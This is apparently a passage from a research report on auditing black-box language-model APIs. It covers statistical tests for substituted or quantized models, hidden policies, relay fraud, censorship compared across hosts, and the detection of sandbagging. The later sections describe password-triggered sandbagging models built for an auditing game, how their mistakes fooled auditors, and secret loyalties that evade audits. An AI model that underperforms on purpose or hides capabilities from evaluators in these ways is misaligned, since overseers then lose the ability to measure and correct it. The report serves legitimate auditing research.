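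### Ranking each reply against a trusted copy

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that needs only one reply per prompt from the service, which also makes it harder for a provider to recognize. The auditor sends 100 ordinary user prompts to the service once each and collects 100 replies to each prompt from a local copy of the model.

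The local copy then scores all the replies. At each position *t*, it ranks every token in its vocabulary from most to least likely. The score of an *m*-token reply is the average logarithm of the ranks of its tokens:

*s* = (1/*m*) Σₜ log rank(*y*ₜ).

A reply made of predictable tokens gets a low score. For each prompt, the auditor calculates the share of the 100 local replies that scored lower than the service's reply, so 37 lower-scoring replies give a result of 0.37. These results should spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the service runs the same model with the same settings, and they tend to bunch up if it doesn't.

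The Cramér–von Mises test measures the bunching. With *n* prompts and the results *r* sorted from smallest to largest, it calculates

*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σᵢ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ)².

With 100 prompts, the smallest result should be near 0.005, the next near 0.015, and so on. The further the results are from these values, the larger *ω*² becomes.

Zhu and colleagues' study is especially relevant to hidden policies because they tried the test on hidden system prompts. They added one of three jailbreak prompts to requests for two small open models, and varied the share of affected requests from none to all. Averaged over that range, the test's power was between 0.86 and 0.90 for all six combinations of prompt and model, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for model equality testing. But jailbreak prompts are supposed to change a model's behavior drastically, and an instruction to be a little vague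 about one subject would probably change the replies much less.

Quantization was harder to detect. On the same scale, the test scored 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three models. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, it scored 0.05, which is chance level for a test with a 5% false-positive rate.

A weakness of model equality testing is that it can flag an endpoint because of a small formatting difference. In a comparison of commercial services, it flagged one company's Mistral endpoint in every trial, while the rank-based test rarely did. The company's software was dropping the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, model equality testing flagged the endpoint only 21% of the time.

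The rank-based test needs a copy of the model that reports the rank of every token, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT-6.

### Watching one service for changes

An auditor doesn't need a trusted copy of the model if they compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a method of doing this that uses few tokens. It involves finding prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely, and setting the sampling temperature as low as the service allows.

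Suppose a model gives "Yes" a score of 4.000 and "No" a score of 3.999, and a slight change to the model lowers the score for "Yes" to 3.969. If no other token is likely, the temperature formula gives these probabilities:

| Temperature | Chance of "Yes" before | Chance of "Yes" after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 49.3% |
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 42.6% |
| 0.01 | 52.5% | 4.7% |

At temperature 1, detecting this change with 80% power would take about 65,000 replies before the change and 65,000 after it. At temperature 0.01, it would take about 10 before and 10 after. The lower temperature helps only because the answers were nearly tied. If "Yes" had started two points ahead, the model would answer "Yes" every time at low temperature, both before and after the change.

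The auditor sends very short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps any that get more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The auditor then records 50 replies to each of five of these prompts. Each later check takes only 15 requests, three per prompt, and measures how much the answer frequencies have changed.

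Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine small models that they had fine-tuned, pruned or altered with random noise. B3IT gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Model equality testing reached 88% but would cost $67 a year.

They also used B3IT to check 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog records the cause of one of them, which was that the company had started sending requests for Mistral-7B to a different, larger model. B3IT had correctly detected that change, but the company hadn't kept it secret.

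B3IT can't detect a policy that was already in force when the auditor recorded the first replies. It also has trouble with models with hidden reasoning, because the first visible token isn't the first one the model generated.

### Is a relay selling the real model?

Customers can't get a trusted copy of a closed model, but they can compare a relay with the official API. Several audits from 2026 do this with very short answers, which keeps the cost low.

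*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, July 2026) asked 165 models in four languages for things like a random number, color or city, at a total cost of $34.44. The answers were far from random. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47, and Qwen3-Max returned 42 all 30 times.

Bruckner compared the answer frequencies using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. The divergence was typically 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers, 0.23 between the same model on two different hosts, and 0.46 between different models. Hosting therefore makes a difference even when nobody has replaced the model. At the cutoff where the test rejected real models as often as it accepted impostors, both error rates were 7.3%. With about 120 requests per audit, they were 10.6%. Those rates are low enough for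 deciding which services to investigate, but too high for accusing a particular one.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, turned a similar idea into a formal test in the fall. It uses five multiple-choice prompts and 50 replies to each. A chi-squared test compares the relay's answers to each prompt with 1,000 stored answers from the official model. The auditor then combines the five p-values:

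*T* = (1/5) Σⱼ tan[π(½ − *p*ⱼ)], combined *p* = ½ − arctan(*T*)/π.

This formula keeps strong evidence from a single prompt. If one p-value is 0.001 and the other four are 0.5, the combined value is about 0.005. A plain average would be about 0.4.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another. Even for the pair hardest to tell apart, the average p-value was about 0.005. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced. But even when the model stayed the same, some models often failed the test after small changes, such as an added neutral system prompt or a different temperature. GPT-6 Sol failed every time after larger changes, such as a new persona.

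#### Obscure facts as a fingerprint

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) designed *KBF* ("Knowledge Boundary as Fingerprint") to withstand such changes. It uses facts that a model only just knows, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. Most models get well-known facts right, so those facts can't tell models apart. On very obscure facts, a model may give a different answer each time. Between these extremes are questions that one model answers consistently and others answer differently. Consistent wrong answers are useful too, since another model is unlikely to make the same mistake.

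The auditor has the official model propose such questions and keeps those it answers consistently under varied settings. The auditor then asks the questions again and counts how often the model contradicts its stored answers. From this count, the auditor calculates *p*₀, a 99% upper confidence bound on the model's normal rate of disagreement with itself. Finally, the auditor asks the relay the same *n* questions. If *k* answers differ from the stored ones, the p-value is

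*p* = Pr(*X* ≥ *k*), where *X* ~ Binomial(*n*, *p*₀).

Fang and colleagues had 317 questions for GPT-5.4, which contradicted itself on about five of them (1.6%). That makes *p*₀ about 4.1%, so a relay would fail at the 0.05 threshold if at least 20 of its answers (6.3%) differed. When they substituted the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano for any of the six flagship models they tested, at least 72% of the answers differed.

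KBF caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price class. It wrongly rejected none of 16 controls, and none of 28 more in September 2026. With only 44 controls, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 7%. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting question preparation.

Fang and colleagues also compared KBF with model equality testing on five models, using six combinations of role prompts, temperatures and added documents. Both methods caught all 60 substitutions. When the model had not been substituted, model equality testing still flagged it in 29 of 30 trials, and KBF in none. Model equality testing detects changes in the distribution of replies, which the settings affect, so its flags would be false alarms only if an auditor took them as evidence of a different model.

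A relay that replaces only some of the replies is harder to catch. In simulations where every question was asked twice, KBF reached 95% power once the relay sent 15% to 34% of requests to a budget model, depending on the pair of models. When the substitute was in the same class as the real model, that share had to reach 22% to 55%.

The stored answers also go out of date. All 16 models stayed consistent with their stored answers for seven weeks. When Fang and colleagues retested 11 of them after six months, GLM-5's rate of disagreement had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. An auditor who still used the old answers could have accused an honest relay. Zhang and colleagues point out that collecting new reference data after every update adds to the cost.

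#### What audits found on the market

Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six relay platforms. Six of the seven were advertised as Claude models, which were the most expensive in the sample. On seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, KBF flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive version on one. The pattern is consistent with relays saving money on the cheaper version, but it doesn't show which model customers got.

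In *What the Middleman Delivers* (November 2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the real model usually got right and cheaper models often got wrong, and asked each question five times. They flagged 7 of the 10 low-price relays and 2 of the 10 that charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a link between price and flagging.

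The most useful part of the study is a retest 11 to 18 days later, in which 7 of 35 combinations of relay and model gained or lost a flag. One relay's version of GPT-6 Astra was 24 percentage points less accurate than the official one in the first round and 3 points less in the second. Another went from slightly more accurate than the official version to 25 points less accurate. The relays may have changed what they served, but Wu and colleagues didn't retest the official API against itself in the same way, so they don't know how often a flag would change by chance.

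Their method could also miss a closely related substitute. In a simulation, GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model from the same company, wrote some of the replies sold as GPT-6 Astra. The test flagged the substitution only 4% of the time when Luna wrote a quarter of the replies, and 78% of the time when Luna wrote half.

Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. A long hidden system prompt or inflated accounting could explain this. At one relay whose balance the researchers could check, the bill included the extra tokens.

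### What a positive result means

A statistically significant shift shows that the service's replies don't come from the reference distribution. Quantization, an update, a new system prompt, rerouting, a hidden policy or an ordinary fault can cause such a shift. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests and went undetected for weeks.

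Testing both wording and knowledge can narrow down the cause of a change. If the wording of replies has changed but KBF finds the same knowledge, the service is probably running the advertised model with different instructions, settings or numerical precision. KBF didn't flag any of the nine quantized versions that Fang and colleagues tried. If the knowledge differs too, a different model is more likely, although an update to the official model could have the same effect. KBF is good at identifying a model even when its instructions change, which makes it unsuitable for finding hidden instructions.

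Auditors should also send each question in a new conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) describes how a model can take on another model's identity from text earlier in the conversation, which could lead auditors to conclude wrongly that a service isn't running the model it advertises.

A negative result is very weak evidence against a policy with a narrow trigger. If a provider weakened only its answers about one dam collapse, the replies about boiling points, random colors and Wikipedia paragraphs would not change, so these tests would miss the policy however many replies the auditor collected.

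Even when a policy affects some of the test's requests, its effect can shrink quickly. If a provider sends a random share *q* of requests to another model, the distribution of replies becomes

*P*service = (1 − *q*) *P*reference + *q* *P*other.

Because the MMD is a squared distance, it shrinks in proportion to *q*². If the provider reroutes 4% of requests at random, the MMD is 0.16% of what it would be under full replacement. A policy that changes every reply to one of 25 prompts also affects 4% of requests, but the MMD is about 4% of its full value, or 25 times as much, because the difference is concentrated on one prompt. Testing suspected subjects separately is therefore better than mixing them into a general sample.

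For an open-weight model, an auditor could send questions about the suspected subject, along with matched control questions, to both the service and a trusted copy. If the replies differ only on the suspected subject, the host has probably added something that targets it. If the trusted copy gives the same evasive answers, the behavior comes from the model's own training.

This approach doesn't work for a policy that the developer of a closed model applies to its own API. Relay audits use the official API as the standard, so a relay that faithfully returned Claude Fable 5's weakened answers would have passed the audit. For such a policy, the auditor has to rely on replies from before the policy began or on other companies' models.

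## What does comparison across models and hosts reveal?

People disagree about subjects such as Taiwan's political status or a company's conduct, so outsiders often can't mark a model's answers right or wrong, even with other companies' models as a baseline. Arbabi and Kerschbaum therefore test whether the model's answers on one subject differ from the other models' answers more than those answers differ from one another.

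An earlier version of the study, Arbabi and Kerschbaum's *Relative Bias* (2025), used the peers' consensus as a stand-in for the truth. The 2026 version assumes only that the peers don't share the suspected policy, not that they are correct or unbiased.

### Measuring the distance

The auditor chooses a target model, a subject and a set of baseline models. The baselines should come from different companies, differ in design and training, and answer the same questions under the same conditions. Arbabi and Kerschbaum used eight services in total. They used DeepSeek-R1 on both DeepSeek's own service and AWS, and Llama 4 both as the open model on AWS and as Meta's chatbot, Meta AI Chat. The other four were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Command R+, Jamba 1.5 Large and Mistral Large.

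An embedding model then turns each reply into a vector, a list of numbers, so that replies with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine distance between two vectors is

cos-dist(*u*, *v*) = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖).

It is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. With *K* models, the score of model *j* on question *i* is its average distance from the other models:

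*δ*ᵢⱼ = [1/(*K* − 1)] Σₖ cos-dist(*e*ᵢⱼ, *e*ᵢₖ),

where *e*ᵢⱼ is the vector for model *j*'s reply and *k* runs over the other models. The model's overall score is the average of *δ*ᵢⱼ over all the questions.

This score doesn't show how the replies differ, so Arbabi and Kerschbaum also had two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, act as judges. On the most detailed scale, a judge rated each reply from 1 (neutral and factual) to 10 (full censorship or refusal). The target's deviation on question *i* is

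*d*ᵢ = target's rating − median of the other models' ratings,

and its overall score is the median of these deviations. They used medians because the steps on such a scale may be unequal. The gap between 2 and 3 may not mean the same as the gap between 8 and 9.

Suppose an auditor suspects model C, uses A and B as baselines, and asks two questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between A and B | 0.02 | 0.04 |
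| Distance between A and C | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Distance between B and C | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Judge's ratings of A, B and C | 1, 2, 8 | 2, 2, 5 |

C's average distance from A and B is 0.11 on the first question and 0.07 on the second, so its overall score is 0.09. A and B are only 0.03 apart on average. The judge rated C 6.5 points above the median of A and B on the first question and 3 points above it on the second, for a median deviation of 4.75.

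Welch's *t*-test compares the difference in average distance with the variation between questions:

*t* = (mean of target − mean of baselines) / √(*s*²target/*N* + *s*²baselines/*N*),

where *N* is the number of questions and each *s* is a standard deviation across questions. In the example, *t* is about 2.7. With 100 questions, that would be strong evidence, but with two, the one-sided p-value is about 0.08.

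Arbabi and Kerschbaum tested the judges' ratings with a bootstrap. A program draws *N* questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the median deviations of the target and the baselines. It does this 20,000 times. If the target's deviation is larger in almost every draw, the result probably doesn't depend on a few unusual questions.

### What the audit found

The audit used 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China, 100 on sensitive US politics and 50 on Meta. These are the average distances for the two models that appeared twice:

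| Service | China questions | US questions | Meta questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's service | 0.0561 | 0.0296 | 0.0340 |
| DeepSeek-R1 on AWS | 0.0286 | 0.0274 | 0.0298 |
| Meta AI Chat | 0.0287 | 0.0330 | 0.0520 |
| Llama 4 on AWS | 0.0259 | 0.0253 | 0.0303 |

On the China questions, DeepSeek's service was more than twice as far from its peers as they were from one another (0.0561 against 0.0227, *p* ≈ 2 × 10⁻²⁸). The judges' median ratings for it were 6 and 7 points higher than for its peers. The AWS copy of the same model didn't stand out on these questions, and neither version stood out on the US questions.

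Meta AI Chat stood out on the questions about Meta (0.0520 against 0.0272, *p* ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁰), while the open Llama 4 did not. The judges' scores showed the same pattern, with Meta AI Chat deviating about 2.5 points more than the baselines but less than DeepSeek. The findings for both companies held with three other embedding models and with rating scales of 2, 4 and 7 points.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum also tested whether the scores track evasiveness. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on four mixtures of replies to China-related questions. Replies from DeepSeek's service, which were often evasive, made up 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each mixture, and Claude's replies made up the rest. Both scores rose with DeepSeek's share, and the difference was detectable after one pass through the training data. But DeepSeek's evasions are blatant, so the test doesn't show that the method would detect a policy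 that makes answers only slightly vaguer.

### Why the two controls matter most

A significant difference from peers is weak evidence by itself. Every group has a most unusual model, and the *t*-test will flag it if there are enough questions. On the US questions, the test flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI Chat. Arbabi and Kerschbaum treat both as false alarms caused by style, because neither judge found these models more evasive than their peers. DeepSeek's service was just short of being flagged on the same questions, with a p-value of 0.08. If the same small difference had persisted over 400 questions, the p-value would have been about 0.003.

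The controls help separate a policy from a model's ordinary peculiarities. R1's scores on DeepSeek's own service and on AWS differ by 0.0275 on the China questions but by only 0.0022 on the US questions. If R1's training or writing style were responsible, the AWS copy should have stood out too. If DeepSeek's service had unusual general settings, its answers should have stood out on US politics as well. The remaining explanation is something that affects answers about China on DeepSeek's service.

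The same calculation gives a weaker result for Meta. Meta AI Chat scores 0.0217 higher than Llama 4 on questions about Meta, but also 0.0077 higher on US politics. Some of the difference is therefore not specific to questions about Meta, which is unsurprising because one service is a consumer chatbot and the other is an API. The chatbot may also run a different version of Llama 4.

A copy of a model without the suspected training is a useful control even when an auditor knows exactly what to look for. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, automated auditors who knew whom the models secretly favored got the smallest model to show its loyalty in 40% of conversations, but the same model without the loyalty training gave answers that looked loyal in 70%.

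### Changing only the country

Questions about China and the United States differ in many ways besides the country. For example, a model may have less information about one country. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, notes that some apparent refusals were replies that the model had no information about the person.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, controlled for topic more strictly. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and set each one in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for organizing a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

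| Models | Refused: China | Refused: foreign democracy | Refused: invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four from Chinese companies | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four from US companies | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The invented places show that unfamiliar city names alone don't explain the result. A model's general caution can't explain it either, because each model serves as its own baseline.

Liu and colleagues' comparison between groups of models was much less stable. They asked whether Chinese models were especially likely to refuse political requests, compared with other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and US models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, two of the four US models, this difference fell to −0.9 points. With all eight models included, randomly relabeling them produced a difference at least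 as large as 18.4 points about 24% of the time.

The gap in refusals between China and the foreign democracy also depended on language, falling from about 62 points to about 20 when Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese. The Chinese models had partly replaced refusals with deflections, such as referring users to official channels. Deflections made up 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting them as failures to help widened the Chinese-language gap, but it remained smaller than the English one.

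Other tests have found more censorship in Chinese. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

### Changing only the route

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) provides the cleanest host control. Spörer gave 20 models excerpts from companies' annual reports and asked about topics such as revenue and cash flow. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions as "high risk" on the API of its maker, Moonshot AI. It answered all 20 when Spörer sent identical requests through a relay that forwarded them to Moonshot's own systems.

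The refusals depended on the route, and the model's training is a poor explanation for them because the same company was apparently running the same model in both cases. Eight of the questions were about Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Six were about Nintendo, whose report had no politically sensitive content, so the filter was probably making mistakes.

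The finding also complicates audits of relays. If a relay refuses less than the official API, it may still be serving the real model through a less filtered route. If an auditor tests a model only through a relay and finds no refusals, the official API may still have a filter. Spörer found no filter for Qwen3-Max, GLM-4.7 or ERNIE 5.1, but accessed all three through relays.

### Is DeepSeek's censorship in the weights or the service?

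Other studies found that some of the censoring comes from R1's released weights, not only from DeepSeek's service, even though the AWS copy of R1 didn't stand out.

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) found signs of both kinds of censorship on DeepSeek's own API. In February and March 2025, they asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. For 12 topics, the API returned an error or an empty reply with no reasoning, which suggests a filter in the service. For another 72, R1 reasoned about the topic, but its final answer contained none of the topic's keywords.

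The second pattern fits behavior learned in training better than a filter that blocks requests. But Qiu and colleagues couldn't see whether DeepSeek intervened between the reasoning and the answer, so they couldn't tell which it was from the API alone. Neither pattern appeared on 20 control topics, but those prompts also left out the words "in China", so the topic wasn't the only difference.

To find out what is in the weights, researchers have to test a copy outside DeepSeek's service. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) report in *R1dacted* that R1's censorship persists when people run the released model privately. They tested R1 on 30 questions in each of 96 sensitive categories, and it censored every question in 66 of the categories. In a larger set of censored replies, R1 usually skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favorable to China, and only 2.7% of the replies were explicit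 refusals.

A judge using Arbabi and Kerschbaum's scale should give such answers high ratings, so a copy that behaved this way on AWS should have stood out. The two studies used different questions, but that alone probably can't explain such a large disagreement. Different instructions or request formatting may have made R1 more likely to reason first on AWS.

The model version may also matter. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025, which CAISI later called the most censored Chinese model it had tested. If DeepSeek's service ran the update while AWS ran the original, different training could explain some of the gap between the two services.

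Related models can also behave very differently. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on R1's outputs, and these censored at most 0.3% of about 10,000 prompts that R1 had censored. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, censored about 13%. An auditor who tested one of these models as "DeepSeek" would underestimate how much R1 censors.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum's host control therefore shows that the two services treated China-related questions differently, but not that the weights are free of censorship. They draw a similar distinction, noting that what users see also depends on later training, moderation and the host's policies. They recommend that auditors always say which deployment of a model they tested.

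Testing a private copy of R1's weights on the same day as both services could help show which behavior comes from the weights, but testers would also need to check that the copy is set up correctly. To rule out a faulty setup before testing DeepSeek V4 on rented hardware, CAISI used the developer's recommended settings and reproduced the model's published score on a science test.

### What the choice of peers can hide

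Most of Arbabi and Kerschbaum's baselines were Western, and they acknowledge that other baselines could have given different results. If most had been Chinese services that refused the same questions, DeepSeek's own service would have looked normal and the AWS copy might have been the outlier. The two would still have given different answers, which is another reason to rely on the host control.

As a safeguard, they propose treating each baseline as the target in turn before the real audit. If both the distance test and the judges flag a baseline, the auditor should remove it or investigate it separately. In their data, only DeepSeek's service on the China questions and Meta AI Chat on the Meta questions were flagged by both. They also argue that ordinary differences between companies add noise to the baselines, so a policy has to cause an unusually large shift to be detected.

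Comparing models and hosts doesn't help detect a policy that every company shares. If all the models gave the same evasive answer, every distance between their answers would be zero. Arbabi and Kerschbaum warn that baselines can agree closely and still share a bias.

Models can also share a bias that no AI company intended. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, links state-controlled media to how models describe governments. In its audits, commercial models answered questions about China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. According to Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026), the affected models included GPT-4o and Claude Opus. An auditor who used these two as baselines for a Chinese-language test would therefore underestimate the same bias in another model.

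The questions may also bias the results, because GPT-4o wrote them under instructions to choose topics and questions likely to reveal differences between models. The results therefore don't measure how often ordinary users would encounter these policies. But both DeepSeek services received the same questions, so the questions can't have created the gap between them. The greater danger is that the question writer will overlook a subject that a policy covers. Arbabi and Kerschbaum say their method is for confirming a suspected policy in a chosen subject, not for searching every possible subject.

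Comparing hosts also has limited use for closed models. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that R1's open weights let researchers separate the model's behavior from external filtering, while outsiders can't tell the two apart in a closed system. Some closed models, such as Claude, are available from several hosts. A difference between those hosts can still reveal a filter on one of them, but not a policy trained into the weights.

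## Can deliberate underperformance be detected from outside?

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a task, is harder to detect than a refusal because the reply looks like an honest attempt, and honest attempts fail for many reasons. The task may be too hard or the instructions unclear. An agent (a model that works through a long task using tools such as a file editor) can also run out of time or memory. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), changing only the computing setup shifted scores on coding tasks by more than the few percentage points that often separate the top models.

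An outsider who finds deliberate underperformance must still work out whether the provider imposed it or the model does it unprompted. Researchers worry about the unprompted case because a model that hides a dangerous ability during safety tests could reach the public with too few safeguards. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that unprompted underperformance could also arise by accident. For example, a model trained to stop refusing might learn to give poor answers instead.

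As with DeepSeek's censorship, comparing the same model across hosts can help show whether the underperformance comes from the service or the weights. But a provider may have fine-tuned the model to underperform, so finding the cause in the weights doesn't show that the model developed the behavior on its own.

A provider can also limit what a model learns. Such a model isn't sandbagging, because it has no hidden ability, but users see the same weak answers.

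For two days in June 2026, Anthropic secretly weakened some of Claude Fable 5's help with AI development. An evaluator who got a poor result on such a task couldn't tell from the answer alone whether the model had failed or Anthropic had held it back. Once Anthropic made this safeguard visible, an evaluator could send the same prompt again. A notice that Claude had switched models would suggest that the safeguard had affected the earlier answer too, but wouldn't prove it, because Anthropic expected the visible version to flag more requests than the hidden one.

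### Tests that need only the model's answers

The simplest test looks for scores below chance. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses gets 25 right on average. The probability that it gets 15 or fewer right is

Pr(*X* ≤ 15) = Σᵢ₌₀¹⁵ C(100, *i*) × 0.25ⁱ × 0.75¹⁰⁰⁻ⁱ ≈ 0.011,

or about 1%. Such a low score suggests that the model recognizes many of the right answers and avoids them. If it knew 80 answers, deliberately missed all of them and guessed the other 20, it would get about 5 right. Psychologists use the same reasoning to detect people who fake memory loss.

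A score below chance can still have an innocent cause. The answer key may contain errors, the wrong options may be unusually tempting, or the scoring software may count badly formatted answers as wrong. An auditor should check for these before suspecting the model.

This test catches only crude sandbagging. If a model could get 90 questions right but aims for 40, its score is still well above chance, so it passes and looks like a mediocre model.

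The pattern of mistakes may reveal deliberate underperformance. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. A mediocre model might get 35 of the easy ones and 5 of the hard ones right. A strong model that knows 45 of each, but replaces correct answers with wrong ones at random until its score falls to 40, would get about 20 of each right. Missing that many easy questions while solving so many hard ones is suspicious.

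Honest models can have strange patterns too. Taylor and colleagues tested models at tic-tac-toe against a perfect player, where the best result is a draw. The small model Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 97% of the time, and some much larger models did worse. A sandbagger can also avoid the random pattern by copying the mistakes of a real weaker model.

An auditor can also give the model matched tasks inside and outside the suspected trigger. If the auditor suspects that the model underperforms on AI research, the model could be asked to write code that speeds up the same calculation, once for a language model and once for a weather forecast. McNemar's test then compares the two versions using only the tasks on which the results differ. Suppose the model attempts 100 tasks in both versions, and solves 15 only in the weather version and 5 only in the AI version. If the version made no difference, each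 of those 20 tasks would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

Random variation between runs weakens the test. If the split were 25 to 15, the model would still have solved 10 fewer AI tasks, but a split that uneven would occur about 15% of the time by chance. Agents vary a lot between runs. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes research at Shandong University in which rerunning an unchanged setup changed the result on a median of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks. Auditors should therefore repeat each task several times.

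An auditor can also keep the task the same but change what the prompt says about its purpose or who will check the work. A model that does well with one version of the prompt and badly with another must have had the ability. But honest models also respond to small changes in a prompt, sometimes for no obvious reason.

### The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested how well auditors could detect sandbagging when someone was trying to fool them. A team of three or four people built five models, and another team of the same size had to determine which were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered general reasoning, coding, hacking challenges, difficult science questions and tic-tac-toe.

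The builders made two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, from Llama-3.3-70B. They trained each one to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, a sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test, to show that it still had the ability.

One question listed musical instruments, including five trombones, along with a couch and four chairs, and asked how many instruments there were. Cedar gave the correct answer, 11, when it had the password, but answered 8 without it. The small model it imitated also got the question wrong, answering 6. Cedar's error looks like an ordinary counting mistake.

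The other three models weren't sandbagging, but the builders gave them features that might look suspicious. To win, the auditors had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to both sandbaggers and at most 50% to each of the others. They spent 160 person-hours working without training the models, then another 80 in which they could train them.

| Model | What it was | Auditors' estimate before training | Estimate after training |
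|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Not sandbagging; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Not sandbagging; sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Not sandbagging; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

Before training, the auditors classified only one model correctly and recommended deploying only Cedar. Coin tosses would have classified two or three models correctly on average. The rules probably led the auditors to state more extreme probabilities than they believed, but they still suspected the wrong models.

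Their one correct verdict was partly luck. They thought it 92% likely that Oak was sandbagging on general reasoning, where it wasn't, and 75% likely on the hacking challenges, where it was.

#### Why the black-box methods failed

The auditors relied heavily on reading the models' answers, often with AI agents that looked for suspicious mistakes. One agent wrongly suspected Baobab of underperforming on purpose because its score on the science questions, 49.9%, was so close to half. The agent also cited faulty arithmetic and gibberish in Baobab's answers.

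The auditors also wrongly expected Yew to be more capable than Llama-3.1-8B, the one model they knew to be honest, so they grew suspicious when it kept repeating commands that had already failed. Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing. Cedar, by contrast, made the kind of mistakes that Llama-3.1-8B makes, so comparing the two revealed nothing unusual.

The auditors also tried to raise the models' scores with worked examples and 16 system prompts, expecting sandbaggers to improve more than honest models. Some prompts, such as Bible verses, shouldn't have helped an honest model, but apparently unrelated text sometimes did. Cedar improved less than Yew and Llama-3.1-8B. The auditors did flag Oak on the hacking challenges, because prompting raised its score there by 8 points.

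Taylor and colleagues later confirmed that the sandbaggers were no more likely than the honest models to incriminate themselves when confronted.

Oak's password, the indentation in the description of the available tools, shows how hard it can be to guess a trigger. Oak underperformed with the usual four spaces and used its full ability with two. An auditor who ran the same challenges with both indentations would have a good chance of finding the difference, but few people would think to try.

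The auditors had done better in a practice game, where they caught one of two sandbaggers by reading answers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and wrongly accused none of the three honest models. That game was easier because the sandbaggers had learned from the answers of a model told to underperform, whose mistakes were more obviously deliberate, and because the honest models had no distracting habits.

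#### What deeper access added

Even before they could train the models, the auditors had more than black-box access. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to look for signs of deception. The probes gave Cedar clearly higher deception scores than the trusted model. But double negatives also triggered the probes, causing false alarms on Baobab, and the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to change their verdict on Cedar.

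The auditors had more success when they fine-tuned each model on a single correct solution to a task from the test. One example can't teach a model much, but it can be enough to make a sandbagging model use an ability it already has. Cedar's scores rose sharply on several tests, and the auditors became almost certain that it was sandbagging.

The auditors ran out of time to try this method on the hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 points, probably enough to expose Oak. The method is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, because honest models can improve too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the auditors continued to suspect it.

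Ordinary customers can't run probes on a closed model, and they can use the training method only if the provider lets them fine-tune it. But they can freely compare services, while the rules of the game barred the auditors from comparing the five suspect models with one another.

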